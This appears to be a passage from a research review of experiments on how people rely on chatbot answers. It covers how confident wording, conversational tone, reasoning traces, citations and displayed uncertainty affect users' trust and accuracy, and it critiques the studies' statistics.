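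In the ratings that remained, the calibration gap was smaller than with ordinary explanations for all three models, and people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was closer to the models' own. Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because people's confidence follows the wording and so becomes more accurate when the wording carries a useful signal. But the result suggests that people judged the ordinary explanations badly because they lacked the information, not because they couldn't have used it.

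Nobody in the experiment actually used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout. Such a user might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or might start to ignore it. (Later experiments tested hedges, meaning phrases that express doubt, as a remedy in their own right.)

Judging the model more accurately also didn't lead participants to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants rated the model's answer and then chose one themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't change this, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who has no better one. Outside the laboratory, that person could look up the answer.

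### Certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the start of an AI's answer to questions about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened confidently ("I'm certain it's...") and about 10% of the time when it opened with doubt. Plain openings, such as "The answer is...", were also relied on nearly 90% of the time, so an answer can sound certain without words like "definitely". The models tested, which dated from 2023, normally gave plain answers, and only about 5% of their answers mentioned confidence unless the researchers asked for it.

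Training seems to be part of the reason. Developers often train AI tools with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Zhou and colleagues tested one that gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases −1.86.

Three more groups of 25 played a 50-round game in which they saw the AI's full answers and got feedback after each round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. In one group, the AI's confident answers were always right and its doubtful ones always wrong, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident group, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% later, when the AI's wording reliably showed whether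 it was right. In the underconfident group, five early answers were doubtful but right. Players made the right choice 66% of the time early on and 98% later.

A few overconfident mistakes seem to do more lasting damage than a few needless doubts. However, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players as suspected spammers, which raises all these scores.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar rely-or-look-up task to 135 bilingual people, 45 each for French, German and Japanese. Everyone saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. Separately, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used strongly confident wording. They then multiplied the two rates:

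overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

| Language | People rely on strong wording | GPT-4o is wrong when it uses strong wording | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is calculated, not observed. Participants saw only the beginning of each answer, so they couldn't reject one for looking wrong. The calculation also leaves out how often a model uses strong wording. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to express its confidence, it used strong phrases in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. In Japanese it used weak phrases 59% of the time, which leaves at most 41% for strong ones. If the calculation included these shares, people would rely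 on about three strongly worded wrong answers per 100 answers in English, about five in German and at most five in Japanese, so Japanese would no longer look worse than German.

The comparison within each person is more informative. The same bilingual people relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones whenever the answer included an expression of confidence, even a doubtful one. Doubtful phrases are common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness or habit. A hedge that reduces reliance in English may reduce it much less when translated. But the experiment tested only five strong and five weak phrases per language, so some of the difference could come from the particular phrases. The absolute rates are even less dependable. People relied on strong English wording 66% of the time in this experiment, compared with nearly 90% in the 2024 one.

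### Conversational style

A chatbot can also sound friendly and attentive without claiming to be certain. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this style on 477 people in a preregistered experiment (one whose plans are recorded in advance). According to a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, received false advice, and rated its credibility. One false claim was that ginger treats cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got a highly conversational version rated the advice more credible than those who got a less conversational one.

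The main effect is better established than the reason for it. The journal abstract attributes the effect to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar, with the same number of participants, attributes it to social presence, the feeling of dealing with a person. The two accounts are compatible, but a company would need to know which is right to decide what to change. In either case, the chatbot gained credibility by seeming less like a machine, as the human-like version did in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment.

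The experiment also tested a verification tool that let people see whether evidence supported the advice. Some participants had no tool, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a verification button before continuing, and the rest could choose whether to click it. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button found the advice less credible, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

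People who choose to check may already have been more doubtful, so comparing them with people who don't check can exaggerate the benefit of checking. The compulsory button gives a fairer test because everyone in that group had to click it. But because all the advice was false, the experiment can't show whether checking helps people separate good advice from bad or makes them more suspicious of everything.

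*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that a warm style made people agree with more wrong answers. Fact-checking tools did not stop people from relying on the chatbot, and whether people used them depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. If that is typical, an optional button mostly helps people who are already careful, and a rate of "nearly half" may mean that the other half would rarely use it.

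### Explanations and reasoning traces

An explanation could help users catch a wrong answer, because a mistake in the reasoning is sometimes easier to see than a mistake in the result. It could also persuade them to trust the answer without helping them judge it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who had enough background to follow the explanations but would struggle to solve most of the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

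There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. The others also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the step-by-step text it wrote before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. The researchers measured what they call false trust, or misplaced trust:

misplaced trust = wrong answers that users judged right ÷ all answers that users judged right

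| What users saw with the answer | All answers judged right | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

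Misplaced trust was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against an answer. These people judged the same share of answers to be right as people who saw no explanation, so they weren't more suspicious overall, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues compare the idea to peer review, in which a reviewer lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. A one-sided argument gives users only reasons to agree. Adding an argument against the answer gives them something specific to examine, and that argument will probably be stronger when the answer is wrong.

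The table doesn't support some of Palod and colleagues' conclusions. Misplaced trust was highest with no explanation, although their introduction says that traces and one-sided arguments increased it by comparison. One-sided arguments did lead people to accept more wrong answers (up four points), but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more (14 points). Summaries and two-sided arguments both beat no explanation on both right and wrong answers, although the researchers say only two-sided arguments did. Full traces were as good as two-sided arguments at helping people separate right answers from wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was 21 points with either, compared with six points with no explanation.

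These rankings are all uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about five points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven. The largest difference in acceptance of wrong answers, between one-sided and two-sided arguments, was 11 points, which could easily be due to chance. This experiment doesn't show that two-sided arguments work, but they are worth testing in a larger trial.

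Two-sided arguments may also make people who know the subject less accurate. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and 62% with two-sided arguments. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly with no explanation and 57% with two-sided arguments. These subgroups are even smaller, but it makes sense that a well-written objection could lead a knowledgeable person to abandon a correct judgement.

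Users' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them judge answers accurately. They rated one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and full traces only 57% of the time, although their judgements were slightly more accurate overall with traces. When users found a trace helpful, they judged 87% of answers to be correct, and 56% of their judgements were accurate. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 36% of answers to be correct, and 67% of their judgements were accurate. A company that chose explanations by asking users which ones they liked would probably pick the most persuasive ones.

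Traces did worse in the LSAT experiment by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, but people there had to solve the problems with the AI's help. Palod and colleagues only asked people to judge whether an answer was right. A long trace may be more useful for judging a finished answer than for working one out.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws in an explanation people notice. The researchers showed each of 800 people one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. They asked everyone whether the reasoning contained an error.

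People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations, so the 39% includes some false alarms. Missing steps are harder to notice because they leave no faulty text to spot. They were also the most common flaw in ordinary output from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations. Not all of these omissions are serious, since a missing step may be obvious to the reader.

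People who missed a flaw in the reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 3.1 out of 7, about the same as people who read sound reasoning (3.2). Those who noticed a flaw gave it 2.0. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error, but the experiment can't show whether agreeing makes people read less carefully or finding an error makes them disagree.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. People reported an error in 50% of explanations with hedges, 47% with the original wording and 41% with confident wording such as "it is evident that". Trust ratings hardly differed (2.6, 2.7 and 2.7), so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

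However, these percentages appear to include the sound explanations, because they average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed explanation. Reporting fewer errors in sound explanations is an improvement, so the overall drop doesn't prove that a confident tone made people worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Park and colleagues say the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people overlooked some real flaws. Chatbot users would probably miss even more in ordinary use, since nobody asks them to look for errors.

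### Explanations with and without sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of explanations and sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, all with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the AI search engine Perplexity supplied the links, which were real and relevant.

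The last two columns of the table below show how often people's final answers would be right at different levels of AI accuracy. They assume that the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers stay the same:

users' accuracy = a × share of right answers accepted + (1 − a) × share of wrong answers rejected

where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users' accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time | Users' accuracy if AI is right 90% of the time |
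|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations alone made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Of the features in this section, links to real sources have the best evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

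People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw neither an explanation nor sources, because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong. They tested 32 candidate questions on another 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. A wrong answer from Theta therefore often matched what the participant already thought. Kim and colleagues didn't use the two-stage method, so the "accepted" figures include these shared mistakes. The differences between rows are more reliable than the absolute levels.

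When an AI is right half the time, users do best with sources alone. Once it is right more than about 57% of the time, they do better with sources and an explanation, because more of the answers the explanation supports are right. At 90%, adding an explanation to the sources would lead users to accept about six more right answers per 100 and about one more wrong one. Leaving it out would make sense only if accepting a wrong answer were about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a trivia question.

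Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a right answer, people said they would ask one 71% of the time without an explanation and 28% of the time with one. When the answer was wrong, the figure fell by almost as much, from 65% to 28%. An explanation may therefore keep people from asking a question that would have revealed the mistake.

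Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had this problem, and people still accepted them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. The difference could come from the questions themselves, since only three were involved and the researchers didn't create the contradictions on purpose.

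### Who checks the sources

Sources seem to help most when people open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rejected 37% of wrong answers when they clicked on a source and 24% when they didn't, though some of this difference probably comes from the kind of person who clicks. People who clicked also took about twice as long, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split between people who always check and people who never do. People may also click more when they are being watched. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher, and the rate of clicking on sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

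Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations that matched the answer, while others got random ones left over from earlier participants' questions.

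Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust rose by less than half a point, or under a fifth of a standard deviation, and citations after the first made no measurable difference.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence for the effect of random citations is weak. In their statistical model, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, so random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.09, so this gain could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The findings that relevant citations raise trust and that people trust them more than random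 ones are better supported. The second finding means that at least some people noticed the difference.

Few participants looked closely at the citations. Each citation appeared as a numbered marker, and people could see the web address by moving the mouse over it. Ding and colleagues counted this as a check, which is a lenient standard because an address shows only where a claim might come from.

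| Experiment | What counted as checking | People who checked at least once | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a link to a source | 39% | 26% |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 42% | 10% |
| Liao and Sundar | Clicking an optional verification button | Nearly half | One answer per person |

In each of the three experiments, about half the people or more never checked anything, though the tasks and definitions differed. By the cost-benefit reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, not checking isn't always a mistake. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, for example, participants had nothing to lose from a wrong answer and may have known the answers to some of their own questions.

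People who checked a citation gave the answer a lower trust rating. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or checking may have lowered their trust. But people who checked and found random citations didn't trust the next few answers any less. Perhaps they saw the citation as a minor fault, or couldn't tell from a glance at the address that the source was irrelevant. Either way, a product with poor citations might not lose its users' trust quickly, even among the minority who check them.

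### Where these experiments differ from ordinary use

Most of these experiments used answers that the researchers had prepared in advance, which let them change one feature and keep the rest the same, but participants couldn't have a conversation with the AI. In real use, someone who doubts an answer can ask again, and may get a different answer or a more persuasive defence of the same mistake. In the think-aloud study, some people lost trust in ChatGPT because its answers to simple questions kept changing, a warning that participants don't get when they see a single fixed answer.

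The experiment by Ding and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because people asked their own questions and got live answers. But the researchers didn't check whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was a mistake or whether an answer with a relevant citation deserves 8.1 out of 10 for trust.

The questions were also mostly ones that participants couldn't answer. Zhou and colleagues chose obscure capitals, and Palod and colleagues chose people who would struggle with the problems. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of presentation, because people who don't know the subject have little else to judge an answer by. The measured effect is probably larger than it would be for a lawyer or programmer working in a familiar field, but it may be about right for a patient who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar diagnosis because they don't know the answer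 either.

Each experiment lasted a single sitting. In the game by Zhou and colleagues, people learned within about 20 rounds how far to trust each kind of wording, but only because they found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Ordinary users often learn that an answer was wrong much later, or never. These experiments can't show whether long-term users are more likely to become better than the participants at judging how far to trust an answer, or to get used to accepting what they read.

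Finally, the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. Kim and colleagues found that an explanation raised people's confidence in correct answers by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when there were no sources, but by only 0.33 when there were. Commercial chatbots combine length, fluent wording, a friendly manner and sources in the same answer, and often deliver the result as a finished-looking document or piece of code. An experiment that varies one of these features can show the direction of its effect, but the size may be quite different in a real product.

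## Experiments on showing the model's uncertainty

A designer can show users how likely an answer is to be wrong, so that they don't have to judge it by its length or tone. An uncertainty display is any sign of this in the interface, whether a percentage, a shaded word, a label or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The designer first has to measure the uncertainty, and the three usual methods measure different things.

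### Where a displayed number comes from

The cheapest method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens as it writes. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescales them to add up to 1, and reads off the one for the option the model chose. Ordinary text needs more work, because a word may consist of several tokens. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, remove the punctuation, average the log probabilities of the tokens in each word, and convert the result into a score:

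word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. The average log probability is −0.27, which gives an uncertainty of 24%. Multiplying the three probabilities instead would give 0.45, or an uncertainty of 55%. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens, but it can also understate real doubt about one token, since a one-token word with a probability of 0.50 would have an uncertainty of 50%.

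A token's probability is the chance that the model would write that token next, not the chance that the statement is true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might begin its answer with "Canberra", "The" or "Australia's", each with a probability of about a third. All three openings can lead to the same correct answer, but whichever word the model picks will have an uncertainty of about 67%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that simple token-based measures count this harmless variety as doubt about the facts. A token can also be probable and wrong. If a model credits Isaac Newton with someone else's discovery, "Newton" is almost certain to follow "Isaac", so any doubt will probably appear at "Isaac". *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) notes that users are more likely to care whether the answer is correct than how likely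 the model was to write it.

The second method is to ask the model for a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This works even when the developer can't see the token probabilities. But the model generates the score as text, so it may not match those probabilities.

The third method checks whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, collect 20 more answers to the same question and have another model judge whether each one supports a given claim in the original:

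confidence in a claim = (answers that support it + half of the answers that are unclear) ÷ 20

If 14 answers support the claim, four contradict it and two are unclear, the confidence is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, with each unclear answer counted as half. Differences in wording no longer lower the confidence, because the judge compares meanings. However, a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it 20 times and score 100%, and the extra answers cost money and take time to generate.

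### How informative the signals are

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared these methods on three sets of factual questions. They also used a small program, trained on people's ratings of hedges, to score the model's ordinary wording. The table gives averages over the three sets for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Signal | Discrimination (AUC, higher is better) | Calibration error (ECE, lower is better) |
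|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Stated number | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The three numerical signals separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The ordinary wording, which is all that most users see, did this worst. None of the signals was well calibrated. Even for agreement among repeated answers, confidence and accuracy differed by 26 percentage points on average. A signal like this can help users decide which answers to check first but still mislead them when shown as a percentage.

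A model's stated confidence also correlates weakly with its token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The average correlation was 0.135, partly because many models gave themselves similar, high scores for almost everything. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, had a larger calibration error in their stated scores (0.29) than models without that training (0.19). Adding remarks such as praise to the prompt could raise the stated scores without bringing them closer to the token probabilities, so a polite user might see a higher score for the same answer.

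A weak correlation doesn't show which of the two signals is at fault. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, both helped tell right answers from wrong ones.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested verbal hedges on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people would find hard. Everyone could search the web, and some participants had no other help. The others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two groups of these participants, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

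| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct final answers | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and raised their accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ measurably from each other in agreement or accuracy, so we can't conclude that first-person hedges protect users better. The group that saw impersonal hedges wanted to use the system more than the first-person group did. This gives a company that cares about repeat use a reason to choose the impersonal phrase, whether or not it helps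 users as much.

The hedges improved accuracy even though the researchers had attached them at random to right and wrong answers, so they carried no information. Accuracy rose because people rejected more of the wrong answers. Trusting all the answers less would not have raised it, since half of them were right. Most likely, the hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. But they were almost as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%), so the hedges may have made them more careful throughout.

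People without AI were at least as accurate as any other group, and they took about half a minute less per question than those who saw unhedged answers. The hedges mostly undid the harm from a tool that was wrong half the time. If the tool had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would mainly have caused unnecessary checks.

### Scores for whole answers, reasoning steps and words

A single answer can contain both sound and doubtful claims, so it might help to show users where the doubt lies. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, most of them graduates and none in medical jobs. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers written by GPT-4o-mini, four of them wrong. The text was the same for everyone, but the display differed:

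- One group saw only the text.
- For the whole-answer group, a bar showed one uncertainty score, which the model had stated itself.
- For the reasoning-step group, a diagram broke the answer into a main claim and the points for and against it, each with a score based on the model's stated confidence.
- For the word group, red shading marked uncertain words, using the token probabilities. Participants could choose how uncertain a word had to be before it was marked.

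| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers | Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word marks raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People accepted right and wrong answers each about six percentage points more often, so the marks didn't help them tell the two apart. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would have made 84% of final answers correct with the marks and 79% without them, so the marks would have looked like a success.

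Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks reassure people about the parts of the text they are reading. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. Most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text has little or no shading, and readers may assume that unshaded text is reliable. Some marks also reflect choices of wording, so someone who looks into a red word and finds nothing wrong may become more confident in the rest. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others found them distracting.

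The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% when there was no display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The researchers think people treated the diagram as a kind of check. It gave them arguments to weigh without leaving the page, and one participant explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. But the arguments and scores came from the model, so weighing them did not verify its answers.

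The group shown the diagram checked less but was not measurably less accurate. Its members searched the web for 34% of the AI's wrong answers and only 16% of its right ones, while people without a display showed no reliable difference between the two. The diagram may have helped people choose what to check. Checking was also of limited use because the questions were so hard. One participant described verifying the information carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

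The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the three displays also differed in how the scores were calculated and how they looked. A diagram of the arguments with no scores might have reduced checking just as much.

None of the displays improved accuracy. Palod and colleagues describe earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions. This can happen because a score doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. Suppose ten answers each have a score of 70%, and seven are right. A user who can't check them, and who would be right only half the time on her own, should accept all ten, so the score doesn't change her accuracy.

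Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a system that turns the doubtful parts of a long answer into a ranked list of things to inspect, with reasons for doubt and suggestions for what to do. In a test with 18 people who couldn't check everything, it made checking more efficient and less tiring than ordinary confidence cues did. The study was small, and it tested the features together, so it can't show whether the ranking, the reasons or the suggestions made the difference.

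### What people take "85% confident" to mean

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted confidence in several ways, and some switched interpretations during the interview. The table applies these interpretations to an answer with 20 claims.

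| What "85% confident" might mean to a reader | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | There is a 15% chance that something is wrong |
| 85% of the answer is right | Three of the 20 claims are wrong |
| 85% of the answer matches its source | Three claims don't match, and the source may be wrong too |
| The AI has already checked the answer | There is no need to check anything |

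The last interpretation is the most dangerous, because it leads users to treat a warning of possible error as a reason not to check. One participant said that she wouldn't need to verify an answer if the AI was very confident, because the AI would already have checked it. Eight interviews can show that these misreadings exist, but not how common they are.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 79% said it was important to know that a chatbot was unsure when it gave health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. About 95% of respondents said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. These reports are hard to compare with the earlier experiments,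 in which about half the participants or more never looked at a source. People may overstate how often they check, or they may check only answers that matter to them.

In the experiment, each of 5,151 US users saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong (one told people to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight). There were six versions of the screen:

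- no indicator
- a label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a separate chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- icons for the sources and a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again.

Before they learned this, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they gave right answers an average of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Signs of confidence made about as little difference, with answers averaging 3.77 when marked as high-confidence and 3.62 when marked as low-confidence. This gap didn't vary measurably between labels, bubbles, percentages and sentences. Even answers marked as low-confidence scored, on average, above the scale's midpoint, "partially accurate".

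The choice of indicator also made little difference. People's ratings of an answer's accuracy did not differ reliably between any two indicators. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Ratings were often no different from those of people who saw no indicator.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. They now trusted right answers almost two standard deviations more than wrong ones. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a chatbot by its accuracy. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence against indicators, because an indicator is meant to help people judge whether an answer is right before they know. A better test would be whether an indicator affects how people treat the next answer.

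People who had seen a high-confidence sign lost more trust after learning whether the answer was right (0.57 points on average) than those who had seen a low-confidence one (0.41 points). These averages combine right answers, which raised trust, with wrong ones, which lowered it. Warren and colleagues recommend cautious displays, partly because they think confident mistakes are especially damaging. In the interviews, one participant said a confident mistake would probably make him give up AI altogether.

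However, answers with high-confidence signs also started with better ratings, so their ratings had further to fall. The larger drop doesn't show that people ended up trusting the chatbot less than if it had made the same mistake with low confidence. The game by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence for caution, because its players still made worse choices in later rounds after a few overconfident mistakes.

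The small effects may partly reflect the design of the experiment. Participants looked at a still image, couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make. The confidence shown was also unrelated to whether the answer was right, so relying on it wouldn't have helped participants.

### Whether "very likely" means very likely

A verbal hedge avoids the question of what a percentage refers to, but small changes in its wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues on trivia answers, 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". Only 25 people judged each phrase, so one person accounts for four percentage points, but the gap between 52% and 92% is still large for phrases that sound like synonyms.

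Readers also disagree about what a given hedge means. To build a reliable set of hedged sentences, Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how confident the sentences sounded, then kept only 12,762. They discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average given by careful raters. Many of the discarded ratings may have been careless, but a rule this strict also removes honest disagreement.

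A model will mislead even a careful reader if it uses a phrase for uncertainty differently from how people do. Duan and colleagues gathered people's interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier psychological studies. They then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were right. The results below are for science questions.

| Phrase | How people interpret it | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
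|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely", the opposite of what a reader would expect. On a set of school maths problems, interpreting its phrases as people do gave an AUC of 0.41, while guessing would give 0.5. The values for individual phrases are uncertain, however, because the researchers estimated them from only 300 questions per set. Their estimate of 0% for "likely" probably reflects a handful of wrong answers rather than a stable meaning.

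Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each use hedges consistently in their own way. They measured each model's confidence by comparing its repeated answers. Within one type of task, a phrase predicted GPT-5's confidence with an average error of 0.11. When they applied a phrase's meaning in one type of task to another, the error rose to 0.26. A user who learned how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" on history questions could therefore misjudge its confidence when it says the same word in maths. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for similar levels of confidence.

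Much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked its phrases in much the same order across tasks (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers counted only sentences with a hedge. For some models, then, users may learn something from whether the model hedges but not from which hedge it uses. A product might do better with two or three fixed phrases than with many different ones.

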